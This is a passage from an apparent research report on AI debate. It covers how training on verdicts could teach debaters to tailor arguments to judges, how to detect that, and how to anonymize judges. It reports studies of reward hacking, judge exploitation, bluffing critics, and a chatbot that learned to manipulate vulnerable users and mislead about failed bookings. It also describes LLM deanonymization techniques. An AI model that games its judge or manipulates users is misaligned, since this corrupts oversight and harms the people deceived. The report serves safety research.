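Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This 22-point gap is much larger than 8.6 points. Differences between the stories may explain some of it, because there were only four and each always used the same speaking order. An experiment on tailoring should still run each debate in both orders, or the effect of speaking order could hide the effect of tailoring.

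An 8.6-point gain from an even start raises the odds of winning by about 42%. That is about half the 81.2% increase for personalized GPT-4, but the baselines differ. Liu and colleagues compared an AI debater with a nearly identical one, while Salvi and colleagues compared an AI with people. The COVID-19 difference of 1.2 points isn't comparable with either figure, because it measures the judges' accuracy when both sides had the profile. The detective result is a useful benchmark for tailoring, because training would do little to encourage the use of a profile unless it won more verdicts than writing impressively for anyone.

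### Why the findings on personalization conflict

The studies differed in the data the persuader had. Demographic facts are a poor guide to a person's outlook, and the donation experiments found that a message based on a wrong guess can do worse than a generic one. Losses from wrong guesses can then cancel out the gains from right ones, even if the right guesses help a good deal. The personas in the COVID-19 experiment were much richer because they included the judge's answers to questions about the disease.

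The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on how good the generic message is. If the common appeal in the park example won 65% of the time instead of 55%, knowing the judge's type would add only 5 points to the debater's win rate instead of 15. A debater that was right about the judge's type 80% of the time would then win 62% with the tailored appeal, so it would do better using the common one. Newer models probably write better generic arguments as well as better tailored ones, so the gap could shrink or grow. A weak generic message will exaggerate the benefit of personalization, so comparing effects across studies requires checking how each study's generic message was written.

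GPT-4 held a conversation in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, whereas the donation appeals and the microtargeted political messages were single texts. Conversation might make personalization more effective, because a speaker can correct a bad guess, but personalization added relatively little in the *Science* experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which also used conversations. One possible reason is that a model without personal data at the start can pick up cues from each reply, so the "generic" condition becomes partly personalized and the difference between conditions shrinks. The same will happen in any AI debate where judges write comments between speeches. If a designer removes the profile and finds no change, the debater may have rebuilt the profile from those comments.

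Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. People may rate a message as persuasive without changing their view, or change their view without acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. The paper therefore treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. Training an AI debater uses neither measure, because the reward comes from the judge's vote.

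The same shift in attitude can change many verdicts or few, depending on how many judges were close to switching. Suppose judges rate the park policy from 0 to 100 and vote to permit sleeping when their rating is above 50. An appeal that raises every rating by five points changes the votes only of judges who were between 45 and 50. The debater's win rate rises by 20 points if 20% of the judges were in that range, but by only 2 points if 2% were. Researchers therefore cannot predict the effect on verdicts in one study from the effect on attitudes in another unless the studies also report how the judges' ratings were distributed.

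Unlike the persuasion studies, a debate has a skilled opponent who answers the tailored argument. In the donation and microtargeting studies, nobody argued back. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the people GPT-4 was trying to persuade argued against it themselves. In a debate, the judge, whether an AI or a paid human, reads arguments from two skilled debaters and defends neither position. None of the persuasion studies measures how a skilled opponent changes the effect of a tailored appeal.

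### How large an effect would matter in training

A one-point advantage in win rate may matter little in a single debate, but it can build up over many rounds of training. In a simple model, a debater can give either a generic argument, which wins half the time, or a tailored one. Each round of training multiplies the odds that the debater tailors by the tailored argument's win rate divided by the generic one's. If tailoring wins 51% of the time, this multiplies the odds by 51/50, or 1.02, each round. The table shows how many rounds it takes for the debater to go from tailoring 10% of the time to 90%.

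| Win rate with tailoring | Win rate without tailoring | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 50% | About 2,200 |
| 51% | 50% | About 220 |
| 58.6% | 50% | About 28 |

In this model, a larger advantage makes the debater learn to tailor faster, but any steady advantage is eventually enough. Real training is noisier and also rewards other things. A gain of a tenth of a point could be lost in random variation in the verdicts, or offset by a length penalty if tailoring takes extra words. A gain as large as the one Liu and colleagues measured would probably still be enough for the debater to learn to tailor.

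A study of personalized persuasion can find no significant effect even when the advantage is large enough for a debater to learn. An experiment with a few hundred participants typically cannot distinguish a one-point effect from zero, and the interval around the detective result is more than 11 points wide. A training run of 100,000 debates can respond to a one-point difference. The upper end of the interval is therefore more informative than whether the effect is significant. A study that found no benefit from personalization and ruled out anything above half a point would be reassuring, at least for a debater with the same data and skill.

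An auditor who wants to know whether a debater will learn to study its judges should measure how much tailoring helps a debater against an uninformed opponent. Measuring only judges' accuracy could miss this advantage. A one-point effect changes 1,000 verdicts in 100,000 debates. If half of those moved toward the better case and half away from it, accuracy would change little, but all 1,000 would still reward the debater for tailoring. An effect of around one point is enough for concern if the verdicts will train a model over many rounds. For a single decision, such as a city council reading one debate about its parks, the effect would probably have to approach the 8.6 points from the detective debates before it added much to the mistakes that judges already make.

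## How training teaches a debater its judges

Training can fit a debater to its judges, so that it does not have to work out who is judging. Most evidence on how this happens comes from models trained to answer questions or advise users, because experiments on training debaters have mostly used questions with known answers.

### What training maximizes

Suppose that the opponent's speeches stay the same, that judge j decides a share w_j of the training debates, and that argument a wins before judge j with probability P(win | a, j). Training pushes the debater toward the argument with the highest expected win rate:

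W(a) = Σ_j w_j × P(win | a, j)

This sum includes only the judges used in training. If one type A judge decides every debate about the park, W is 70% for the care appeal, 55% for the common appeal and 30% for the order appeal. The debater learns to make the care appeal every time, which wins only 30% of the time before a type B judge. In the simple model where each round multiplies the odds of using an argument by a ratio of win rates, a debater choosing between the care and common appeals would go from using care in 10% of debates to 90% in about 18 rounds.

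With more than one judge, the result depends on the mix of judges and on whether the debater can tell them apart.

| Judges in training | Appeal the debater learns | Win rate in training | Against type A | Against type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type A judge | Care | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| A pool with 80% type A, no cues | Care | 62% | 70% | 30% |
| A pool with 60% type A, no cues | Common | 55% | 55% | 55% |
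| A pool with 60% type A, clear cues | Whichever suits the judge | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Without cues, the care appeal is best whenever more than 62.5% of the training judges are type A. The same threshold applied to a debater's estimate of one judge's type, but here it applies to the share of type A judges in the pool, and the debater makes no estimate. Training on a pool with 80% type A judges therefore produces the same debater as training on a single type A judge.

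The opponent also learns what persuades its judges, so with a type A judge it would come to argue from care, perhaps claiming that shelters would serve people better than tents. The debates might then contain almost nothing about public order.

*Reward hacking* means raising a reward without doing the task better, and judge hacking is reward hacking in debate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can keep exploiting the biases because, unlike the noise, they don't average out over many debates. People would disagree about whether a preference for care in the park debate counts as quality or bias, but the debater gains from it either way.

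### Fitting one judge

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what models learn from a judge that carries over to questions they never trained on. In 814 training runs of 750 questions each, they taught two small language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

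Models that learned to exploit a grader's errors about single answers mostly could not do so on new questions. The researchers built one grader to accept an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new ones.

When a judge made errors on a whole kind of question, the errors did spread to other questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused to name 5% of the capitals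 when they accepted all 12 answers and 90% when they rejected all 12.

Training also exaggerated the judges' leanings. One judge rejected 84% of a model's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with it refused 89% of the first group but only 5% of the second. The formula for W suggests that debaters could also exaggerate a judge's leanings, since the best argument is the one that wins most often, however small its lead. For example, a debater trained with a judge who slightly favors arguments from care could learn to use almost no other kind.

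Preferences about the form of an answer also carried over. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance conclude that a model can learn any grader preference it can detect from the question or from the form of its own answer. An appeal to care is a form of argument that fits many questions, so a preference for it would probably carry over too, but this is an inference. Yue and Vance did not test open-ended writing, and their models were far smaller than current frontier models.

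A debater trained this way might still be able to argue differently. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to name. So an auditor who asks a debater for an order appeal and gets a good one learns little about which appeal it would choose unprompted.

Kenton and colleagues saw a related pattern in a mathematics experiment that compared training with an LLM judge to training with an automatic answer checker. The gap in reward between training questions and new ones was much smaller with the judge. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to solve the problems, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes on every question while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, testing a debater on new questions with the same judge will mostly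 show that it has learned to convince that judge.

### Fitting the majority of a pool

Many systems replace human raters with a model trained on their ratings. Irving and colleagues suggested doing the same for debate, using a model trained on human verdicts as the judge. Such a model learns from people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was. Developers usually combine ratings without identifying the raters, so the model averages over people with no record that they differed.

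The averaging can hide how contested a question is. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared the scores that reward models gave to pairs of answers. The gap between the two scores was similar whether raters had disagreed or agreed about the pair, even when the models had trained on every rater's label. A judge built this way could favor the care speech in the park debate as strongly as it would favor a correct sum over an incorrect one.

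*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats. A model trained on the average preference learns to give direct answers, which suits the 60%. The paper also cites findings that models systematically mispredict minority raters' preferences even when they predict the majority's well. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which majority voting under-represented some social groups before any model had trained on the labels.

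In the park example, a small error of this kind is enough to change which appeal the debater learns. Across the judge pool, which is 60% type A, the care appeal wins 54% of the time and the common appeal 55%. A learned judge that reproduced those rates exactly would train the debater to use the common appeal. If it underestimated type B judges' dislike of the care appeal and put that appeal's win rate at 57%, the debater would learn to argue from care in every debate. The debater would then be tailored to type A judges, even though the designer had recruited judges who disagree.

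### Learning to recognize types of judge

Models can learn to recognize the people who wrote their training data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) took three datasets of questions and sentences written by paid workers and trained a language model to tell which worker had written an example. The model's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most prolific workers in one dataset, but were below 0.5 in the largest dataset, which had 380 workers.

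Models also did worse on examples written by people whose work they had not trained on. In one dataset, accuracy on new authors was up to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. These workers wrote the examples, which gives a model much more information about them than a verdict alone gives about a judge. A judge who writes comments between speeches is more like these workers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can teach a model to treat a small group of people differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful habit or plan. At first, every user rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage the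 harmful behavior.

They then made only some users exploitable. These users' descriptions contained hints, such as heavy dependence on the chatbot, while the other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and give the rest appropriate advice. It learned this even in a version where the descriptions did not say the exploitable users were gullible.

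The formula for W shows why such a small group can matter. When cues separate the groups, the debater can choose a different argument for each, and a group's size affects how quickly the debater learns but not which argument is best for that group. If 2% of judges in the park example were type B and their comments showed it, the debater would learn to use the order appeal with them, since it would have about 2,000 chances to learn over 100,000 debates. Without cues, it would use the care appeal for everyone.

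This tailoring would be hard to see in overall win rates. In such a pool, a debater that uses the care appeal for every judge wins 69.2% of the time, and one that recognizes the type B judges wins 70%. Williams and colleagues had the same difficulty with standard tests. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

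Attempts to prevent the behavior were only partly successful. Mixing in safety training data reduced it little, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in a booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. In its written reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor reading a debater's private reasoning is unlikely to find an admission of pandering.

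In another of their settings, users asked political questions that hinted at their opinions, a cue closer to what a debate judge might reveal. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with even extreme views. A debater with an assigned side could learn to use such cues to choose which reasons to give.

The users were simulated, and the researchers chose in advance which ones would reward bad behavior and gave those users descriptions that hinted at it. Real judges would give weaker cues. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who score it, so it can only learn tactics that work on average across them. They make an exception for raters who converse with the model. Judges who comment or ask questions during a debate also do this.

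Recognizing a type of judge is also different from learning one judge's habits. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers trained language models to predict how particular people would rate a text. Giving the models raters' identities or demographic traits barely improved their predictions for raters they had not seen. A debater that had learned a few judges' habits would probably gain little from that with a new judge, unless the new judge gave similar cues and responded to the same appeals.

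### What happens when debaters train on verdicts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was, by its own account, the first paper to report that training models to debate significantly improved judges' accuracy. The debaters argued over two possible answers to questions about long texts, and had to defend the wrong one half the time. Since each question had a right answer, the experiment does not show how debaters would learn to argue about values.

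In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained without a critic came to rely on an authoritative tone, on shortcuts, and on text that imitated the judge or an opponent. When the model trained against a critic that was also learning, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for longer. With an answer checker, accuracy reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point difference, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

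Debate reduced exploitation of the judge but did not eliminate it. With a limit of 150 words instead of 100, the critic wrote more aggressively and sometimes dominated the debate. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, but adding a rebuttal by the first debater offset much of the damage. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. One prompt told the critic to put truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack. Training could weaken an instruction to ignore the judge's outlook in the same way if tailoring wins verdicts. On the other hand, when the researchers told the first debater to give wrong answers, it went back to solving the problems during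 training, apparently because correct solutions won more often.

Another experiment from 2026 had a less favorable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker LLM judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win by making spurious criticisms, and it exploited the judge more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because the model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of the problems and the researchers had restricted how much it could reason. Carro and colleagues reviewed both results and call debate a promising training protocol, but they describe preventing the exploitation of judges as an open challenge.

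In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the effect of having a critic separately from the effect of training one. Instead of training models, it generated many candidate answers and critiques and kept those that a weak judge scored highest. On ten programming questions, choosing the answers the judge scored highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. Because the method selects answers separately for each question, it cannot show whether a trick learned on one question would carry over to others.

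A critic helps with mathematics and code by pointing to errors that the judge can check, but an appeal fitted to a type A judge may contain no error. The experiments also provide little evidence about recognizing types of judge. In the DeepMind experiment, one frozen model judged every debate and wrote nothing that the debaters could read, so they could learn only that judge.

### The gap between training judges and unseen judges

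The sign of tailoring is a win rate that rises on the training judges but stays flat or falls on judges never used in training. The table shows how this would look in the park example, where the debater starts by using its three appeals equally often, trains with one type A judge, and faces the same opponent speeches throughout.

| Share of debates with the care appeal | Training judge (type A) | Unseen judges, 60% type A | Unseen type B judges |
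|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% | 59% | 53% | 43% |
| 100% | 70% | 54% | 30% |

The win rate rises by 18 points with the training judge but by only two with unseen judges. Even that two-point rise is misleading, because it includes a 22-point fall among type B judges. A designer should therefore report results for each type of judge as well as for the pool.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in models that were not debating. The researchers trained models with small LLM judges and had a much larger model score the trained models too. All the trained models eventually received very high scores from their own judges, but those whose judges scored without reasoning first ended with very low scores from the larger model. When the judges reasoned first, the larger model's scores also fell as training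 continued, but less severely.

The gap can also be small. In *Autorubric* (2026), an independent judge rated a model as improved after training, but by less than the training judge did. The independent judge evaluated newly generated answers, so differences between the answers may account for part of the gap.

A better procedure has both judges score the same text. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this every 20 training steps, using the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference in strictness shifts one judge's whole score curve up or down, so the warning sign is that the curves move apart during training. A stronger judge would not be neutral on the park question, so the designer needs several unseen judges whose outlooks are known and differ.

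A model trained with a judge needs to be tested with new judges as well as on new questions. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, tests on held-out questions with the same judge, and acknowledges that it has no measurements across judges. The results on capitals and mathematics suggest that a model can apply what it has learned about a judge to new questions, so its win rate on them could be high even if it would do worse with other judges.

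Self-play can hide a rise in win rate, because when one model argues both sides, one side's gain is the other's loss and the average is always 50%. Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by matching debaters against opponents saved at slightly earlier and later points in training. To look for a gap in win rate between training judges and unseen judges, a designer can have the current debater argue against a fixed early opponent and show both groups the same transcripts.

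Unseen judges may share the weakness the debater has learned to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a study by Zhou in which models trained against LLM judges won more approval without becoming more accurate, and their errors also fooled judges from other model families. In Yue and Vance's experiments, when one judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others from different developers also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A small gap between training and unseen judges is therefore better evidence when the unseen judges include people, and when the designer has checked that the unseen judges don't share the training judges' leanings.

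A debater that has learned to recognize types of judge can also show no gap between familiar and new judges. In the first table, the debater that uses whichever appeal suits the judge wins 70% of the time with every type A and type B judge, including new ones that give the same cues. A swap test can detect this debater but would miss one fitted to a single judge, so an auditor needs to run both the swap test and the comparison with new judges before release.

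If a gap does appear, the new judges may just be harder to persuade. Geva and colleagues faced a similar problem with new authors, whose examples might have been more difficult. They moved a small share of those examples into the training data, and accuracy on two of the datasets quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the main problem had been unfamiliarity with the authors. A designer could likewise continue training a copy of the debater briefly with the new judges. If its win rate with them rises quickly and its arguments change, the original debater had probably fitted its old judges. If little changes, the new judges may be harder to persuade.

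## Hiding who the judge is and finding what still leaks

A debater needs cues to recognize what type of judge it faces, so a designer can try to remove them. Residual inference is what the debater can still work out about the judge afterward. Hiding the judge's identity doesn't help if training has already fitted the debater to one frozen judge. For debaters that do rely on cues, most of the evidence comes from privacy research on people who post online, which suggests that removing names protects a writer much less than one might expect.

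### Names and profiles

A designer can give each judge a meaningless label and remove usernames, photographs, biographies and questionnaire answers from everything the debaters see. This does almost no harm to the debate, and the designer can keep a private list of who is who to check for conflicts of interest. If the debaters had a judge's name, one with web search could use it to find the judge's letters to the newspaper, and a model may have already learned about a prominent judge from its training text.

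Removing a judge's name does not reliably hide who the judge is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts, and the researchers stripped out names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%). About 90% of the names it gave were right, and each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than most.

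They also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they use AI. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It also named two people whose details contradicted the transcripts. The researchers checked the matches by hand but could not be certain of them. A single interview is closer to what a judge provides than years of forum posts, but these scientists had described research projects that few other people share. A judge writing about parks mostly mentions concerns that thousands of people have.

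A short list of candidates makes identification easier. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision. A city that announces its panel of 30 judges would give a debater a far shorter list, so the designer should keep the panel's names private as well.

### Language, timing and other metadata

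The language a judge writes in suggests her country or community, and the time she posts suggests her time zone. A long delay after one speech may mean that she found it hard to follow or answer. A designer can translate every comment into one language, remove the timestamps, and release all text at fixed intervals. Translation loses some precision, and the intervals must be long enough for the slowest judge, which slows every debate. If judges comment only after the verdict, hiding the timing doesn't slow the debate.

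### Restating the judge's words

After these steps, the remaining cues are in what the judge wrote. Another model can restate that text, but an ordinary paraphrase is not enough. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) found that a paraphrasing model barely reduced the accuracy of guesses about a writer and badly damaged the text. Commercial anonymizers mask names, addresses and similar items, so they miss indirect cues. In one of the paper's examples, a writer mentions walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams, which places the writer in Glendale, where a Super Bowl halftime show made the shark famous.

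Staab and colleagues used one model to guess a writer's traits and explain which words revealed them. A second model rewrote those passages, and the first guessed again from the new version. The researchers tested this on comments by 426 Reddit users and eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4 then made the final guesses.

| What happened to the text | Traits GPT-4 guessed correctly |
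|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% |
| A commercial anonymizer masked it | 66.3% |
| Three rounds of guessing and rewriting | 45.3% |
| Five rounds of guessing and rewriting | 41.6% |

Much of the improvement came from the guesser's feedback, since GPT-4 hid more in two rounds with feedback than in five without it. Each round cost less than four cents per comment, but the loss of meaning was a more serious drawback. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the rewritten text 0.79 for keeping the original meaning after one round and 0.67 after three. The commercial anonymizer scored only 0.47, because it left gaps where the masked words had been.

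Broad facts about the writers were harder to hide than narrow ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's city 1.3% of the time and the country 46.1% of the time. The country is probably more useful to a debater, because attitudes to religion and policing differ a good deal between countries.

The topic of a text can also reveal traits of the writer. After rewriting removed every mention of the writer's sex from a text about which shade of lipstick to wear, GPT-4 still guessed correctly that she was a woman. Staab and colleagues were unsure whether to count such cases as failures of anonymization, because the guess relied on a stereotype rather than on anything in the text. A designer should count them, because a stereotype that is usually right still helps a debater win.

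The eight traits did not include politics, religion or moral outlook, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. Staab and colleagues warn that their method is not guaranteed to work against a stronger guesser. To adapt it for debate, a designer should use the debater model itself as the guesser and ask it for the judge's type, since the rewriting has to keep the debater from inferring that. The judge should approve the final wording, because a restatement that changes her meaning will lead both debaters to answer a point she did not make.

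Even so, restating the judge's message cannot hide a cue that is the point of the message. Staab and colleagues mention someone who posts an email address so that people can write to them. No anonymizer can hide the address without making the post useless. Similarly, suppose a judge asks who will clean the park in the morning. A model can change her spelling and remove her age and street name, but it has to keep the question for her to get an answer, and the debater still learns from the question that she cares about cleaning.

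*IncogniText* (2024) rewrites a text so that a guesser infers the wrong trait, and reports that this reduced leakage by more than 90%. Applied to a judge, this method would attribute concerns to her that she does not have. It could also fail against a trained debater if the rewriter always made each of two types of judge sound like the other. The debater could learn to reverse its guesses, so guessing wrong 75% of the time would be as useful as guessing right 75% of the time. To prevent this, the rewriter would have to choose the type to imitate at random, regardless of the judge's true type.

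### Past verdicts and written feedback

A debater can infer a judge's type from her past verdicts, without any text. Suppose a debater made the care appeal to a judge last week and won. The care appeal wins 70% of the time with type A judges and 30% with type B, so the debater's estimate that she is type A rises from 60% to 78%. If it had lost, the estimate would have fallen to 39%. After two losses it would be 22%, and the order appeal would be the best choice. On average, a debater that knew two of her verdicts on its care appeal would win about 60% of the time in the next debate, compared with 55% without them. Verdicts on the common appeal wouldn't help it identify her type, because both types accept that appeal equally often.

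The designer can keep verdicts out of the debater's prompt and memory, but training still needs them as the reward. The designer can, however, prevent the debater from linking a verdict to the same judge in later debates, so each judge should get a new label for every debate.

A judge's writing can reveal who they are even when their name is hidden. Lermen and colleagues divided Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, with a gap of a year between them. Models summarized each set, searched for similar summaries, and compared the most likely matches. The models searched for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates and matched about a third of the users with 99% precision. These users had each written hundreds of comments, far more than a judge would, but the risk grows as a judge writes more. In a test that used only opinions about movies, the models matched 3.1% of users who had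 discussed one movie in both sets and 48.1% of those who had discussed at least ten. A designer can reduce the risk by limiting how many debates each judge takes, although this means recruiting and training more judges.

Without written feedback, debaters lose a way to learn which explanations judges could not follow. One compromise is to combine many judges' comments and give debaters a summary that describes the group rather than any one judge, for example, that several judges did not understand the cost comparison.

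### Uniform judging instructions

Debaters can learn about a judge from her instructions if they can see them and the instructions differ between judges. If one judge's instructions allow her to weigh religious reasons, or set a lower word limit than everyone else's, the debater has a cue about her before the first speech. A persona-based judge's persona is also a cue if it appears in a prompt that the debater shares. Giving every judge the same instructions, number of rounds and word limits removes these cues.

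Hiding who the judge is means that a judge who needs more background can no longer ask for it in advance. The designer can offset this by giving everyone extra help, such as a glossary attached to every debate, even though many judges won't need it. Judges will also interpret a phrase such as "the stronger case" differently, so the debater can still try to guess how a particular judge reads it.

### What concealment cannot reach

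A judge's choice of question can reveal her type. Suppose judges pick their questions from a menu, and type B judges are three times as likely as type A judges to pick the one about parks. A debater that knows this estimates a 33% chance that a judge who picks it is type A, so the order appeal is its best choice before the debate starts. Assigning questions at random solves this problem for paid judges, but not for someone who brings her own question, like the one about a vacation in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues.

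The subject also affects how much a judge's later comments reveal. Lee and colleagues found that subjects that gave away people's party on Debate.org also tended to do so on Reddit (a correlation of 0.67). GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama model largely agreed on which subjects were revealing. A designer could therefore test subjects in advance and expect the ranking to hold roughly for other writers. The drawback of avoiding the revealing subjects is that they are often the ones the designer wants debated.

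Even if the judge's identity is perfectly hidden, a debater learns in training which appeals win most often across the pool of judges. If the judge is a model from the same family, the debater may share many of its leanings and need no cue to predict which arguments it will favor. Questions that a judge asks during the debate can also reveal who it is, but they are harder to remove because the debate may need them.

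### Forbidding the use of a cue: the French ban

When hiding a judge is impractical, a rule can instead forbid people to use the cues that remain visible. France did this for human judges in 2019. Article 33 of its justice reform law, printed in the Journal officiel (2019), made court decisions available free online and masked the names of the parties. Judges' names stay visible unless disclosure would threaten someone's safety or privacy, but nobody may reuse judges' identity data to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, real or supposed.

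The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 1425* (2018) introduced the ban. According to the explanation attached to it, the sponsors wanted to prevent people from saying, for example, that one judge is harsher than another or sides more often with women than with men. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. According to Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"*, judges were reportedly alarmed by public information suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum claims. French lawyers soon asked for similar protection.

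Members of parliament challenged the ban, arguing that better knowledge of judges' decisions would make litigants more equal. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld it, reasoning that the legislature wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing their court strategically. The challengers' point about equality also applies to debate. If one debater has met a judge before and its opponent has not, a ban on compiling records preserves the first debater's advantage.

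Critics objected that the ban restricts research. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) argues that it covers even traditional legal analysis of individual judges, and that it was partly a response to a machine-learning study that found large differences between judges in asylum cases. An auditor of AI debates needs that kind of study to learn whether the judges differ. The designer should therefore keep the records that link judges to verdicts and give them to auditors, but not to debaters.

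A French working group has since proposed, almost unanimously, masking the names of judges, clerks and lawyers before decisions are published (Ministère de la Justice, *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice*, 2025). It also proposed masking addresses, localities and some dates, because these help readers identify people. The group was responding mainly to insults and threats against named judges on social media. Its draft law also keeps the ban on profiling, and professional users could get fuller versions of decisions under an agreement.

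A ban on profiling judges is harder to enforce against an AI debater than against people. French law deters people who can be caught publishing or selling an analysis of a judge, but a debater may form a profile without writing it down, and training can weaken an instruction not to form one. The designer therefore needs to know how much a debater could gain from the cues that remain after hiding the judge's identity.

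### The value of what still leaks

The value of a cue is the best win rate a debater can reach with it, minus the best it can reach without it. If c is a cue and a is an appeal, then

Value = Σ_c P(c) × max_a P(win | a, c) − max_a P(win | a)

In the park example, the best win rate without a cue is 55%, from the common appeal. Suppose that the debater can guess the judge's type, and that the guess is right 75% of the time for type A judges and for type B judges alike. It will guess type A in 55% of debates (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). When it does, the judge really is type A 82% of the time, and the care appeal wins 62.7%. In the other 45% of debates, the judge is type A only 33% of the time, and the order appeal wins 56.7%. The overall win rate is

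0.55 × 62.7% + 0.45 × 56.7% = 60%

The guess is worth five points. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| How often the guess is right, for each type | Best win rate | Gain over no cue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 0 points |
| 60% | 56.4% | 1.4 points |
| 70% | 58.3% | 3.3 points |
| 75% | 60.0% | 5 points |
| 90% | 66.0% | 11 points |
| 100% | 70.0% | 15 points |

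The debater gains nothing from guessing the judge's type until its accuracy passes about 53%. At that point, a guess of type A first raises its estimate that the judge is type A above 62.5%, where the care appeal becomes the best choice. Because most judges are type A, a guess of type B makes the order appeal the best choice only when accuracy passes about 71%. To keep the gain below one point, the designer has to hold accuracy below about 58%. If rewriting cuts accuracy from 90% to 70%, it removes more than two thirds of the gain but leaves enough for training to reinforce.

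Partial concealment affects judges unevenly when the debater guesses their type correctly between 53% and 71% of the time. At 65% accuracy, the debater makes the care appeal to judges it takes for type A and the common appeal to everyone else. Its win rate rises from 55% to about 65% with type A judges and falls to about 46% with type B judges, some of whom hear the care appeal because the debater mistakes them for type A.

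### A ceiling on the gain

The table depends on knowing how each appeal fares with each type of judge. A designer who does not know this can still put a ceiling on the gain by using the *mutual information* between the cue and the judge's type, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the type on average. Its unit here is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. The ceiling is

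Value ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the mutual information in nats. The derivation has four steps.

1. Take the appeal that is best after a particular cue. Without the cue, that appeal could not have done better than the best appeal for the whole pool. So the gain from the cue is at most the rise in this one appeal's win rate when the debater's estimate moves from the pool's shares to the new estimate.
2. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the rise cannot be larger than the distance the estimate has moved. With two types, this is the change in the estimated probability of type A.
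3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this distance is at most √(D / 2). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the new estimate is from the old one.
4. The average of D over all the cues is the mutual information I. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the average gain is at most √(I / 2).

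In the park pool, a guess at the judge's type that is right 75% of the time carries 0.126 nats of information about that type. This limits the gain from tailoring to √(0.126/2) ≈ 0.25, or 25 points, while the actual gain is 5 points.

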